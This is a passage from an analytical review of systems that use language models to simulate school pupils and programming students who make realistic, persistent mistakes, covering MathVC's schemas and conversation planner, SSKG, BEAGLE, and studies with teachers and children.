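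The explanation with the best experimental support is that the prompt contains too little information about the student. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o details of what the student knew instead of only a skill level, its programs became more like the student's own, with average similarity rising from 2.27 to 3.32 on a five-point scale. Neither condition included a step for revising the program. GPT-3.5's average fell slightly, from 3.33 to 3.24, so the model has to be able to use the details. Even a precise description may not be enough. In *StudentSim*, GPT-5.4 matched individual chess players' moves only 23% of the time, compared with 51% for simulators trained on their games.

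### What teachers noticed

Giving the model a mistake to start from keeps it from immediately solving the problem perfectly, but teachers still find the simulated pupils odd. In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored simulated sixth-graders in mathematics. For each problem, GPT-3.5 first produced a wrong solution, then played a pupil who believed it was correct.

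Ten of the teachers found the simulated pupils rather attentive, and eight noticed little emotion in them. The teachers' real pupils often felt frustrated, afraid or embarrassed when confused, and some gave up or went quiet. The simulated pupils always tried again. They also used complex language and formulas, asked few questions of their own, and sometimes immediately understood things a child would learn gradually. Some dropped their mistakes too readily, and one teacher said that "a human student is not going to immediately abandon a solution". The simulated pupils wrote 68% of the words in their conversations, while students in comparable conversations between people wrote 12% to 34%.

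The teachers' ratings were more favourable than these complaints suggest. The 90 teachers judged 79% of the 2,861 conversations to be typical of a sixth-grader. The other 21% were longer, and the pupil overcame the confusion in only 43% of them, compared with 83% of the typical ones. So a pupil who stayed stuck often seemed less realistic than one who learned easily, although most of the interviewed teachers recognised getting stuck as normal. Eleven of the 12 interviewed also thought the lack of emotion might come from communicating only in text. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may have different faults.

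### What a valid simulated student requires

Yuan and colleagues require the student to make consistent errors, which they call "fidelity of error", and otherwise to perform at its assumed level, which they call "boundary of competence". The second requirement rules out both expert shortcuts and random mistakes. They also require "epistemic consistency", which means that the gaps and misconceptions in the student's specification must explain its mistakes, and that the pattern must hold across problems with the same structure and over several turns of conversation.

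Real children are less consistent than this. Two-thirds of the teachers Martynova and colleagues interviewed said that simulated pupils sometimes lost track of the conversation, and just as many said that their own pupils did too. A realistic simulated pupil should probably make some careless slips as well as systematic errors. The developer can include slips in the specification at a stated rate, so that a teacher can still tell them from misconceptions.

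Yuan and colleagues propose a five-level label for how fully a developer has specified a simulated student. At E0 the developer leaves the student's knowledge and errors undefined, and at E1 the developer specifies a set of skills or errors that never changes. At E2 the student's knowledge follows an outside signal, such as its place in the curriculum. At E3 stable misconceptions or incomplete methods cause the errors, and at E4 the developer fits the student's knowledge, and the way it changes, to data from real learners. Alice's "Bad" at mathematics would be E0, and the lists of skills that Apartsin and colleagues used would be E1. The label describes only the design, so a model can still solve a problem correctly when the developer has fully specified a misconception.

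### Two pupils who score 60%

An invented example shows the need for systematic errors. Two simulated pupils, Ida and Max, take the same subtraction test. Ida has the misconception described earlier and takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Max knows how to subtract but makes a random slip on 40% of questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Ida | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 34 (wrong) |
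| 82 − 25 | 57 | 63 (wrong) | 57 |
| 67 − 41 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 94 − 52 | 42 | 42 | 43 (wrong) |
| 71 − 38 | 33 | 47 (wrong) | 33 |

Both get three out of five. Ida misses the two questions that require borrowing from the tens column, while Max's mistakes could have fallen anywhere. If b is the share of questions that require borrowing, a pupil's expected score is

score = b × (accuracy with borrowing) + (1 − b) × (accuracy without borrowing)

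For Ida this is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and for Max it is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6. We can't work out the two accuracies from a single score. On a test where 80% of the questions require borrowing, Ida would score 20%, and we would still expect Max to score 60%. A good lesson on borrowing should raise Ida's score to 100% and leave Max's unchanged.

Which questions a pupil missed can help show whether the mistakes come from a faulty method or random slips, but five questions are too few to be sure. A pupil who makes two mistakes at random has a one in ten chance of making them on exactly the two borrowing questions. The wrong answers are better evidence, because Ida's method produces 63 and 47, and random slips would rarely give both.

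A trainee teacher who practised on Max would find no misconception to diagnose. Developers also use simulated students to train AI tutors by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the tutor based on a reward for how well its teaching works. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) points out that this requires students who behave realistically. A tutor that practised on pupils like Max could gain or lose reward because of their luck, regardless of what it taught them.

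An and colleagues ran into the same problem when testing their simulator, SSKG, which decides outside the language model whether the student answers correctly. Its near-expert, average and struggling students scored 85.2%, 57.8% and 44.1%. For comparison, the researchers scattered the same number of errors over random questions. The scores were nearly the same, at 85.9%, 57.8% and 44.6%, but the errors fell in different places. For a simulated student who was weak in early algebra, SSKG's error rate was 21.7 percentage points higher on that skill than on the others, compared with 6.2 points for the scattered errors. An and colleagues had no data from real students, so they could show that the errors fell in the intended places but not that real students with those gaps would make as many.

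## Symbolic schemas of what a character knows and gets wrong

A developer can keep a structured record of what a character knows, called a schema, and have the model consult it before each reply. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Kane and Schubert, 2023) uses schemas to store a character's habits. The schema for "I work in a bookstore" names the activity in a header, then lists the conditions that hold before, during and after it, the goals of the people involved, and the usual steps. One precondition is that the character's shift has started, and the steps include welcoming customers and organising the shelves when the shop is empty.

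GPT-3.5 wrote these schemas by expanding each one-line fact about a character into a short passage about the routine, then sorting the passage's contents into the fields. During a conversation, a search program finds the schema closest to the user's last message and puts that schema's header and five most relevant facts in the prompt. In one example, the user mentioned losing a job at Petsmart, a chain of pet shops. The model asked why when it had only the basic profile, but with the schema it recommended books about pets and talked about working in a bookshop.

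Raters found the replies written with a schema more engaging in 39.5% of comparisons and the ordinary replies more engaging in 24.2%. They had no preference in the rest and often disagreed with one another. Kane and Schubert did not test whether the schemas made the characters more consistent, and their schemas describe only what is true of the character. A schema for a weak pupil needs false entries that agree with one another.

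### From a correct solution to a mistaken pupil

Yue and colleagues give each simulated pupil in MathVC a schema of this kind. They start with a task schema, which divides the correct solution into sub-tasks and lists the variables and values in each. GPT-4 generates this schema from the problem and a step-by-step solution. A program then checks the format, and GPT-4 regenerates the schema if it is wrong.

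The task schema for the soup-stall problem has eight sub-tasks. Martha, the stallholder, wants to sell 500 mugs of soup, each with a bread roll, at $1.25. In a survey of 40 people, 10 chose leek and potato, so she should plan for a quarter of 500 mugs, or 125 servings. A bottle costs $5 and holds ten servings, so she needs 12.5 bottles and must buy 13. She also needs 8, 20 and 10 bottles of the other three flavours, and $102 worth of bread rolls.

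The character schema is a copy of the task schema, edited to match what one pupil believes. To make Alice's schema, the program gives the model the task schema, her profile and a list of common mistakes, and asks whether she would make a mistake. If so, the model picks one or more mistakes from the list and returns the variables to change, with their new values. In the paper's example, the model picks the mistake of forgetting to round up. The other choices are assuming that Martha will buy equal amounts of every soup and miscalculating 40% of 500 as 125.25.

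Changing the number of bottles affects three other values. If b is the number of bottles of leek and potato soup, then

soup cost = 5 × (8 + 20 + b + 10) = 190 + 5b

total cost = soup cost + 102 = 292 + 5b

profit = 625 − total cost = 333 − 5b

The table shows the correct values, the values in Alice's schema, and what a pupil would get by never rounding up anywhere in the problem.

| | Correct | Alice's schema | Never rounding up |
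|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles of leek and potato | 13 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Soup cost | $255 | $252.50 | $250 |
| Total cost | $357 | $354.50 | $350 |
| Profit | $268 | $270.50 | $275 |

The model kept Alice's answers consistent by changing all four values. If it had changed only the number of bottles, Alice would have planned to buy 12.5 bottles of leek and potato and then quoted a soup cost of $255, which doesn't follow from her plan. A classmate trying to trace her mistake would have found two unrelated answers.

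It had to work out the new values itself, because the schema stores each value as a plain number and gives the calculation only in a comment, which a computer ignores. If the schema stored formulas instead, as a spreadsheet does, a program could update the dependent values whenever another value changed.

The last column shows a different problem. Alice's schema has 12.5 bottles of leek and potato, but it rounds 7.5 bottles of carrot and coriander up to 8 and 37.5 packs of white rolls up to 38. Her mistake carries into the later arithmetic, but she doesn't repeat it in the other places where she should. Yuan and colleagues put MathVC at E3, the level for students whose errors come from stable misconceptions, but in this example Alice seems to have made a single slip. This may be because leek and potato soup is the only item she forgets to round up in the list of mistakes.

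### How the schema shapes a reply

Before a character speaks, the model chooses what the reply should do, such as stating a plan or asking a question. It then lists the relevant sub-tasks and their values from the character's schema, and uses them to write one sentence in the tone of a middle-school pupil. For Charlie, a classmate who is good at mathematics, the model lists the popularity of the four soups as 15%, 40%, 25% and 20%, and Charlie then reports those figures to the group. The prompt also includes the statement that the character believes its schema is completely correct.

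The listing step exists because characters sometimes quoted values that differed from their schemas, even when the prompt included the whole schema. Yue and colleagues tested the step on a small set of problems and checked the replies by hand. They were satisfied with all of the replies written with the listing step and 92% of those written without it.

In the second version of the MathVC paper, the system relies on the prompt to keep a character's replies in line with its schema. Yuan and colleagues write that MathVC also has a controller that filters or regenerates any reply mentioning a variable outside the schema, but that version of the paper doesn't describe one.

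A character must also be able to learn. During the conversation, a component called the schema modifier prompts the model to judge whether the character's beliefs should change. If so, the model writes a short piece of code that edits the existing schema. For example, when a classmate explains that shops sell only whole bottles, the modifier can change Alice's 12.5 to 13.

The researchers compared this with having the model regenerate the whole schema. They were satisfied with every edited schema but only 73% of the regenerated ones. Regeneration took longer, and the model tended to add comments such as "Note: this variable is incorrect". The schema is supposed to contain only what Alice believes, and it goes into the prompt for her next reply, so a comment like this reveals to the model that her answer is wrong.

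The model has less opportunity to add such comments when editing, because it writes only the changes. For Alice's first schema, the prompt also forbids comments in the list of changes. Comments already in the task schema could cause a similar leak. The comment beside the number of bottles shows 125 divided by 10 and rounded up, so a developer would need to remove or rewrite it when changing the value to 12.5.

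The researchers made both comparisons on five development problems rather than the ten test problems, and they judged their own system's output. The gap between 73% and 100% is probably large enough to matter, especially since the unwanted comments explain it. The gap between 92% and 100% is less certain. Neither comparison measured whether a pupil stayed in character through a whole conversation. In a separate comparison, adding character schemas to a prompt that already listed common mistakes raised human ratings of the characters from 3.30 to 3.50 out of 4.

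### Two conversations that go wrong

One of the researchers tried MathVC by playing a pupil called Daniel. Bob, a simulated classmate, said the group needed exactly 12.5 bottles of leek and potato soup. Daniel replied that they should round up to 13, and Alice agreed. A few turns later, Alice repeated that they needed 13 bottles "since we always round up", but gave the soup cost as $252.50 and the total as $354.50, both based on 12.5 bottles.

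The most likely explanation is that the schema modifier changed the number of bottles in Alice's schema but not the costs. This is an inference, since the paper does not show her schema at that point. The modifier may instead have changed nothing, and the model may have taken the 13 from Daniel's message, which was also in the prompt, and the costs from her old schema. Storing formulas would prevent the problem in the first case but not in the second, where the program would need to check the reply against the schema.

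MathVC did not assign this mistake to Alice, though a real child might also correct the number of bottles and forget to recalculate the bill. A pupil talking to her might reasonably conclude that she had not understood rounding, even though her schema might already contain the right number of bottles. When Daniel objected to her total without saying why, Charlie supplied the correct figures and Alice accepted them at once.

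In another sample conversation, the characters work out how many video games a boy called Steve has after starting with 5 and collecting 99 more over three years. Yue and colleagues present it as a success because Alice makes a real mistake by leaving out the first 5 games. In the printed extract, however, Charlie is the first to give the total as 99, although his profile describes him as good at mathematics. Alice agrees and suggests that they "double-check the starting number just to be sure", which is the number he left out. Charlie then gives the right total of 104 and explains what she missed.

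The conversation contains the right kind of error, but the wrong pupil says it first, and the pupil who should believe it points out its cause. The raters read whole conversations and scored how coherently the characters' understanding developed. A test of the schema itself would compare each number a character gives with the value in its schema at that turn.

The character schema records what a pupil believes about the problem, but not what the pupil has promised to do. Yue and colleagues found that a character who had taken on one sub-task sometimes went on to do another. They suspect the model gives more weight to the current topic than to earlier instructions. A developer could add a field for promises, though the modifier would then have to keep it up to date.

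### Deciding the answer before the model writes

In MathVC, the language model chooses the mistake, calculates its consequences and writes the reply, so its knowledge of the right answer can affect every stage. The Stochastic Student Knowledge Graph (SSKG) of An and colleagues reduces this risk by using a separate program to decide whether the student gets the question right and which answer the student gives. A language model then writes an explanation in the student's voice.

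The program works from 864 pieces of knowledge taken from an algebra textbook. Each is a statement with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "translating a sentence" has as its first step "locate the 'equals' word". A student's profile gives each piece a probability that the student has mastered it. The program draws these probabilities from 0.85 to 0.99 for a near-expert, 0.50 to 0.70 for an average student, and 0.10 to 0.30 for a struggling student.

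The researchers also listed the pieces of knowledge that each exam question requires. In one question, Alan's car travels 25 miles per gallon, gasoline costs $4 per gallon, and he wants to spend $5 less on it each week. The question asks for an equation that gives how many fewer miles, m, he should drive each week. The correct answer is (4/25)m = 5, because each mile costs 4/25 of a dollar. To find it, a student has to convert units and translate the sentence into an equation.

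For each step, the program makes a random draw to decide whether the student knows it. If so, there is still a 5% chance of a careless slip. The student answers correctly only by succeeding at every step that counts:

P(correct) = 0.95p₁ × 0.95p₂ × … × 0.95pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the student has mastered step i. Definitions, such as what a variable is, do not count towards the result, so a student who forgets one may sound hesitant when explaining but can still get the answer right.

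Alan's question has six steps that count. With each probability in the middle of its range, a near-expert would complete all six about 45% of the time, an average student about 3% of the time, and a struggling student almost never. These figures depend heavily on how finely the researchers divided the work. Three of the six steps are parts of translating the sentence: finding the word that means "equals", translating what comes before it, and translating what comes after. The program treats them as independent, although a real student who can do one can probably do the others. Counting them as one step would raise the average student's chance from 3% to about 11%.

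When An and colleagues stopped counting failures on definitions, accuracy rose by 14 to 19.5 percentage points, depending on the student. The program lets a developer control precisely which students do better than others, but their actual scores depend partly on choices such as whether to count these failures.

SSKG can also choose a wrong answer that fits the mistake. If the student fails at converting units in Alan's question, the program selects (25/4)m = 5, which inverts the cost per mile. The model then explains the answer as a unit-conversion mistake. In all 1,895 simulated responses, the answer in the explanation matched the one the program had chosen.

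But the program chose only 19 of roughly 775 wrong answers in this way. It picked nearly all the others at random from the three wrong options. A teacher could therefore learn something from which questions a simulated student missed, but usually very little from which wrong answers the student chose.

The program also treats each question separately. An and colleagues define the graph so that mastery can change over time, but their experiment uses a single moment. To simulate a lesson, a developer would need rules for how teaching changes the probabilities.

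### Keeping a programmer stuck on the same error

*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) simulates students over a longer task, in which they write Python programs for problems such as the motion of a bouncing ball. A beginner may run into the same error many times before understanding it, but a language model tends to use the error message to fix the program at once, even when prompted to act like a beginner.

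BEAGLE tracks 24 skills in programming, physics and mathematics using Bayesian knowledge tracing, a long-established way of estimating what a student has learned. For each skill, the program keeps a probability L that the student has mastered it. It also assumes that a student who has mastered a skill slips 5% of the time, and that one who has not succeeds by luck 20% of the time. After a success, the new estimate is

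L′ = 0.95L / (0.95L + 0.20(1 − L))

The program then adds a quarter of the gap between the estimate and 1, to allow for learning from practice. A student's estimate starts at 0.10 for every skill. A success raises it to 0.35, and the allowance for practice raises it again to 0.51. A failure lowers it to less than 0.01, but the allowance then raises it to 0.26. The program describes a skill to the model as unknown below 0.3, partly known from 0.3 up to 0.7, and mastered at 0.7 or above.

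These rules let a student improve with practice, but they do not stop the model from using knowledge the student should lack. BEAGLE therefore lets a developer block skills. The student always fails at a blocked skill, and the prompt treats the skill as if it did not exist. Practice cannot unlock it, so the student needs a tutor's hint about that skill.

In one example, the researchers blocked Python's library of mathematical functions. The simulated student then tried to calculate the sine of an angle by dividing the angle by 90, which gives 0.33 for 30 degrees instead of the correct 0.5. The model generated this mistake to get around the missing skill, so blocking can produce errors that the developer did not write in advance. The developer also has less control over these errors than over an entry in Alice's schema.

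BEAGLE uses two further measures to keep the model from quietly correcting the student. First, it splits the work between a Strategist prompt, which sets a goal and writes an instruction, and an Executor prompt, which writes code to carry out that instruction. The Executor is meant to implement even a bad instruction rather than look for a better one. Second, BEAGLE hides the details of error messages while the student is in an impulsive phase, so the model is told that the program failed but not why.

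A separate part of the program controls when the simulated student plans, writes code, checks the result or reflects, and for how long. The researchers fitted its timings to records of nine sessions with real students. Without this part, the simulated students' mix of writing and debugging code differed much more from that of real students.

### How to read the 86.2%

Wang and colleagues measured how often the same type of error recurred later in a run. The rate was 86.2% for BEAGLE and 7.8% for plain prompting. When they merged the Strategist and the Executor into one prompt, BEAGLE's rate fell to 65.3%, which is good evidence that separating them helps. The table compares BEAGLE with some of the alternatives, all limited to 30 steps. SimStudent is an older simulator that follows written rules, and the researchers ran the others on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

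| Method | Errors that returned | Average steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 7.8% | 6 | 100% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 26.4% | 7 | 100% |
| Prompt with examples | 56.7% | 22 | 60% |
| Examples and description of study phases | 75.0% | 28 | 22% |
| BEAGLE | 86.2% | 29 | 10% |
| SimStudent | 92.0% | 30 | 0% |

Plain prompting solved the problem in about six steps, so its errors had little time to return. BEAGLE usually ran for nearly the full 30 steps. Across the table, errors returned more often in longer runs. The researchers wanted some of this, since a student who keeps making the same error will take longer. But the difference between 7.8% and 86.2% reflects both run length and the tendency to repeat errors, and comparing runs of equal length would help to separate the two.

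A higher rate is not necessarily more realistic. Wang and colleagues consider 86.2% realistic because it lies between the rate for plain prompting, which they regard as far too low, and the rate for SimStudent, which repeats errors mechanically, but almost any rate would fall between those two. A better standard would be how often real students repeat the same errors on the same problems.

The recurrence rate is also weak evidence of how well BEAGLE tracks knowledge. When the researchers removed the knowledge tracing, the rate rose slightly, to 90.2%, while an LLM judge's rating of realism fell from 2.44 to 2.33 out of 3. They suggest that the knowledge tracing affects what the errors look like more than whether they persist. Hiding the error messages probably accounts for some of the repetition, since a student who cannot see what went wrong is unlikely to fix it.

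Stronger evidence of realism comes from a test with 71 people, ranging from beginners to professional programmers. Each watched 12 recordings of a program being written, half from real students and half from BEAGLE, and judged which were real. They were right 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to judge recordings as real, and correctly identified only 43.4% of BEAGLE's. Graduate students and professionals did no better than beginners.

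This shows that BEAGLE's work looks plausible, even to experienced programmers. But the judges did not know what each student was supposed to know, so they could not assess whether a simulated student with a given gap in knowledge behaves as a real student with that gap would. The data from real students were also limited. The main comparison of behaviour used 23 sessions, 10 of them in a system where students program with blocks instead of writing Python.

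### What the developer has to supply

All three systems work without retraining a language model, but they require a good deal of preparation. For MathVC, the researchers took common mistakes from published teaching materials for some problems and wrote their own for the rest. For SSKG, a language model drafted a list of the knowledge required for each of 379 questions, and people then checked the lists. For BEAGLE, a professor and two doctoral students identified the skills from records of real students.

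This work has to be redone when the subject changes, though some of it may carry over to related problems. BEAGLE was built around physics tasks, but it kept its timings for an applied mathematics problem and errors still returned at least 79% of the time. Someone did have to list the mathematical skills the new problem required. Language models could do more of this preparation now than when Yue and colleagues built MathVC, although a person would still need to check that real pupils make the listed mistakes.

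Running the systems also takes time and money. MathVC calls the language model several times for each reply, so a real pupil has to wait while the program updates a schema, chooses an intent and writes a sentence. Yue and colleagues warn that errors can build up across these steps. A wrong value in the task schema would pass into every character's schema, and the characters meant to be good at mathematics would then agree on a wrong answer. SSKG calls the model only once for each response because an ordinary program makes the decisions, but it answers multiple-choice questions rather than holding conversations.

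The schemas work best where a problem has definite steps and correct values. A developer can make Alice bad at arithmetic by changing a 13 to 12.5. A surly shopkeeper's behaviour depends on who comes in and what they want, so the developer would have to write down what he does in each kind of situation instead of changing a number.

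## Meta-planning: controlling the course of the conversation

A character schema records what Alice believes about the soup stall, but not when she should say it or to whom. When Yue and colleagues let MathVC's three classmates talk without anything to organise the conversation, it often began with a solution.

With plain profile prompting, for example, Bob starts the problem about Steve's video games by greeting the group and immediately working through the first year, counting 5 games to start with, 12 bought and 5 for Christmas. Alice later adds up all three years, remarks that she is "not great at math", and reaches the correct total of 104. Nobody suggests dividing the work in the printed extract.

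Alice is out of character here, but Bob, whose profile describes him as good at mathematics, could easily work out the first year. Even if every character matched its profile as well as Bob does, the group would still be unrealistic, because real pupils spend time figuring out what the question asks and deciding who will do what. The group would also be little use to the human pupil, because the problem would be solved within a few messages.

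One likely reason is that the program asks the model for one reply at a time. The next step of the solution is nearly always a sensible thing to say about a mathematics problem, so each reply moves the group towards the answer. MathVC therefore adds a meta-planner, a module that tracks the stage of the conversation and chooses which character speaks next.

### Stages and speakers

Yue and colleagues took their stages from PISA, an international programme of school tests that includes a description of how people solve problems together. For each stage, they wrote a list of dialogue acts, which are intentions a speaker might have for a turn. The table shows the five stages and some of the 22 acts.

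| Stage | What the group does | Examples of dialogue acts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding | Agrees on what the problem asks | Present an understanding of the task; ask a clarifying question |
| Team organisation | Divides the work | Volunteer for a role; ask for agreement on the roles |
| Planning | Decides how to calculate each quantity | State a plan; second someone's plan |
| Execution | Does the calculations | State a result; ask a question about a result |
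| Validation | Checks the answer | Summarise the results; reflect on what they imply |

Every conversation starts in the first stage. A component called the stage monitor prompts the language model with the conversation so far and a definition of each stage to determine whether the group has finished the current one. If so, the group moves to the next stage, and the session ends after the last one.

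In a second component, speaker control, the model predicts who will speak next. After a message that begins "Hey Bob, you made a mistake", for example, the next speaker is probably Bob. If only the human pupil should reply, the program waits with no time limit. If one of the characters could also reply, the program gives the pupil 10 seconds to start typing before the character takes the turn.

These components do not always produce a sensible discussion. In the trial where a researcher played a pupil called Daniel, he greeted the group and suggested that they work together. Alice proposed splitting up the tasks, and nobody discussed what Martha needed to find out about her soup stall. The characters then volunteered for research, project management and writing, roles that do not suit a problem made up almost entirely of arithmetic. The stage monitor may have advanced to the next stage after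 a single greeting, or the model's replies may not have followed the current stage.

### Choosing an intention before the words

The stage and the speaker don't determine what the speaker should do. When Yue and colleagues had the model write replies directly, every character in the planning stage stated a plan, and none asked a question for the others to answer.

MathVC therefore has the model choose a dialogue act before it writes the reply. The prompt contains the character's schema, the conversation and a list of possible acts. The model notes which values the group is discussing, looks up what the character believes about them, and describes what the character will do next.

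In an example from the prompt, Bob has just told the group they need 500 servings of tomato soup. Charlie's schema lists 200, so the model decides Charlie will disagree and explain his figure. A separate prompt then turns this decision into a reply. The same procedure should work for a mistaken character. If Alice's schema also listed 500, she would have a reason to support Bob.

The model writes its own description of the act, using the list as a guide. Yue and colleagues also tried having it pick an act from the list. They were satisfied with 85% of the acts the model described in its own words and 59% of those it picked. They suspect the listed acts are too general to be much help. For instance, "Ask a clarifying question about an action plan" does not specify whose plan or which part of it. As in their other comparisons of prompt designs, they judged their own system's output on a few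 development problems. Both versions used dialogue acts, so the comparison does not measure how much the acts contribute.

### The full evaluation

Yue and colleagues tested the whole system on ten problems with two groups of characters. In one group only Alice was bad at mathematics, and in the other both Alice and Bob were. All the speakers were simulated. Two student raters read every conversation, in shuffled order, and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The character score was for whether each pupil's understanding developed coherently and suited the profile, and the procedure score was for whether the conversation progressed as a real one would.

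The researchers compared five systems. The simplest used profile prompting alone. The second added domain knowledge to the prompt, including common mistakes, the stages, the possible acts and the way middle-school pupils talk. The third added the character schema to this second prompt, the fourth added the planner instead, and the fifth was the full MathVC.

| System | Character score | Procedure score |
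|---|---|---|
| Profile prompting | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| With domain knowledge | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| Domain knowledge and schema | 3.50 | 3.20 |
| Domain knowledge and planner | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| Full MathVC | 3.73 | 3.53 |

Surprisingly, adding the planner (fourth row) lowered the character score by 0.30 and did not improve the procedure score, which it was meant to raise.

Yue and colleagues traced this to the name of the stage. In the planner-only system, the program put the current stage into the prompt for the character's reply. When that prompt included a phrase such as "execute actions for problem-solving", the model tended to carry out those actions and give the result. This made weak characters too capable and the conversations unnaturally short.

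In the full system, the stage determines which acts the model can consider, and the prompt for the reply contains only the chosen act. A character in the execution stage might then be told to ask Bob how he got his figure, which gives the model less reason to solve the problem.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The full system adds both dialogue acts and character schemas to the planner-only system, and the researchers did not test the planner with only one of them. The schemas could account for much of the improvement in the character score, since they also raised it without the planner. The procedure score is better evidence for the acts, because the schemas alone raised it by only 0.05.

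### How much weight the scores can bear

The study is small. Ten problems, two groups of characters and two raters would give each system 40 ratings per scale, and all the averages in the table are consistent with that number. If so, the planner's apparent effect on procedure, a fall from 3.15 to 3.10, is a difference of two points in the total of 40 ratings. Its effect on the character score is a difference of 12 points, which is harder to dismiss.

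Yue and colleagues ran significance tests on three of the five systems. Full MathVC scored better than the prompt with domain knowledge on both character (p = 0.008) and procedure (p = 0.010). The prompt with domain knowledge scored better than profile prompting on character (p = 0.044), but not clearly on procedure (p = 0.075). They left the schema-only and planner-only systems out of these tests, so the finding that a planner can do harm is based on average scores and what they saw in the conversations.

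The two raters also used the scale differently, averaging 2.95 and 3.40. They largely agreed on which systems had the better characters (rank correlation 0.94) but agreed less about procedure (0.65). The researchers acknowledge that the raters probably had little experience of mathematics discussions, and gave them detailed notes to compensate.

Those notes also define a successful conversation as going through shared understanding, team organisation, problem-solving and validation, which are more or less the stages the planner imposes. A group of real children who got on with the problem without assigning roles could therefore lose marks. A fairer test would mix simulated conversations with transcripts from real classrooms and ask experienced teachers to tell them apart. The paper names GPT-4o as the model in one place and GPT-4-turbo in another, so anyone repeating the experiment would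 have to guess which one to use.

### Characters who forget their jobs

The planner gets the characters to divide up the work, but it does not make them stick to their own parts. In MathVC's version of the video-game conversation, Alice agrees to work out how many games Steve buys, Charlie takes the part about the Christmas gifts, and Bob agrees to calculate the total. Charlie then announces the total instead of Bob.

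Yue and colleagues list this as one of the two main faults they found. They suspect that the model's focus on the current topic causes it, but they did not test this. To fix it, they suggest a memory that stores earlier assignments and retrieves them when a character needs them.

The planner seems a good place for that memory, because the division of work concerns the whole group rather than one pupil's beliefs. It could record that Bob has taken on the total. Speaker control, which currently relies only on the dialogue, could then give him the turn when the group reaches that step.

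The other fault is that characters tend to offer an opinion without explaining how they reached it. The planner can choose an act such as answering a question, but a pupil can do that by stating only a number, which leaves a human partner little reasoning to examine or correct.

### What pupils made of it

The evaluation involved no children. In February 2025, Yue and colleagues began a pilot study that asked middle-school pupils in Virginia to comment on the prototype. Government Technology's *University LLM Simulates Student Teaming on Math Problems* reports that the team ran studies with 14 middle-school students. Yue said that one comment was "it felt just like a real classroom", and that some pupils became more motivated because they wanted to answer before the virtual pupils did.

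These remarks, passed on by the system's lead developer, are encouraging about realism and motivation, but they aren't evidence that the pupils learned any mathematics. To measure learning, researchers would need to test pupils before and after using MathVC and compare them with others who spent the same time working alone or with classmates. With only 14 pupils, such a study could detect only a large effect.

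Several of the same researchers later studied a similar system in more detail in *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They worked with 24 pupils at a five-day summer camp. The system had the same five stages, a stage monitor, speaker selection, schemas and dialogue acts. Its two simulated pupils were Alice, who was weaker at mathematics and changed her mind readily, and Bob, who was stronger and wanted a good reason before changing his.

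The pupils solved problems in groups without AI, then alone with Alice and Bob, and on another day in groups of two or three with Alice and Bob. They completed questionnaires about the workload and how their group got on. The table shows the averages for the four measures that differed significantly. The first two range from 0 to 20, and higher scores mean more demanding. Higher scores on the other two mean a better experience of the group.

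| Measure | Pupils only | With Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 9.62 | 5.67 |
| Physical effort | 4.90 | 8.48 |
| Social attraction to the group | 6.50 | 5.21 |
| Coordination on the task | 5.54 | 4.76 |

The last row is a poor result for a system whose planner is meant to coordinate the group. The evidence is not strong, since the p-value is 0.047 and the researchers tested several measures. It also doesn't show that the planner caused the problem. Typing into a chat window makes it harder to work together, even with other people, and the pupils always did the session without AI first. The study didn't test Alice and Bob without a planner, and coordination might have been even worse if they had been free to give away the solution.

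The pupils' comments are more informative about the planner. Some found the characters "teachery", and one said "we wanted to figure it out together". Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a procedure that reflected an adult's idea of how to solve a problem. They point out that the PISA framework was designed for analysing people's performance afterwards, so they had to adapt it to guide a live conversation. A sequence of steps that describes good collaboration in hindsight may feel like a lesson to the people being led through it.

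Timing also caused trouble, because one of the characters took the turn if a pupil did not reply within a set interval. One pupil complained that the AI gave the answer too quickly when there was still thinking to do. But characters that waited to be asked would not have satisfied the pupils either. In a survey on the last day, 12 of the 16 pupils who gave valid answers put a partner that "only shows up when I ask for it" among their five least-liked features. Speaker control would need to distinguish a pupil who is thinking from one who is stuck, which is hard when both leave the text box empty.

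### When staying in character is unwelcome

Lyu and colleagues deliberately gave the characters human failings, and the pupils mostly disliked them. When a character repeated a suggestion, pupils thought the program was broken or not listening, and one called it "very mean". The researchers had intended some of this repetition to show the stubbornness of a classmate with a firm opinion. One pupil objected to the weaker character because "we have to coach the AI".

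Similarly, nine of the 16 pupils in the survey listed a partner that "is still learning and sometimes makes mistakes" among their least-liked features, and four said this alone would stop them from using it. The teachers Martynova and colleagues interviewed had nearly the opposite complaint, that some simulated pupils gave up their mistakes too easily.

A teacher in training needs a pupil who still holds a misconception after a poor explanation. These children, however, were designing an ideal partner for their own work, so they preferred a competent one. A developer who keeps a weak pupil in character may therefore end up with one that children would rather not work with. The study did not measure learning, so it does not show whether explaining a mistake to Alice would have helped the children learn.

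### Planning a whole lesson

In *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents*, Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to a class with a teacher. In their system, SimClass, language models play typical classroom roles alongside a real student, and a control mechanism runs the teaching automatically. They tried it with users in two real courses and analysed the sessions with the Flanders system, an established method for classifying what teachers and students say in class.

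They found active exchanges between teacher and students and among the students. These exchanges are reasonable evidence that the controller produces a lively class, but weak evidence that the students stay in character, since a simulated student could ask and answer plenty of questions while knowing far more than it should.

Tran, Dang and Nguyen argue in *SAGE* that a virtual classroom needs both a well-structured teaching plan and lively interaction, and their system combines the two. MathVC lacks such a teaching plan. Its stage monitor checks whether the group has finished a stage, so the conversation can move on from planning when Bob and Charlie have agreed on a plan that the human pupil does not understand. A controller with a teaching plan could hold the group back until the pupil has explained the group's plan, though this might make the characters seem even more like teachers.

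### Putting the controller inside the prompt

MathVC runs its planner as separate calls to the language model. *Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the controller in the character's own prompt. Its characters are for training people such as therapists, who might practise on a simulated patient.

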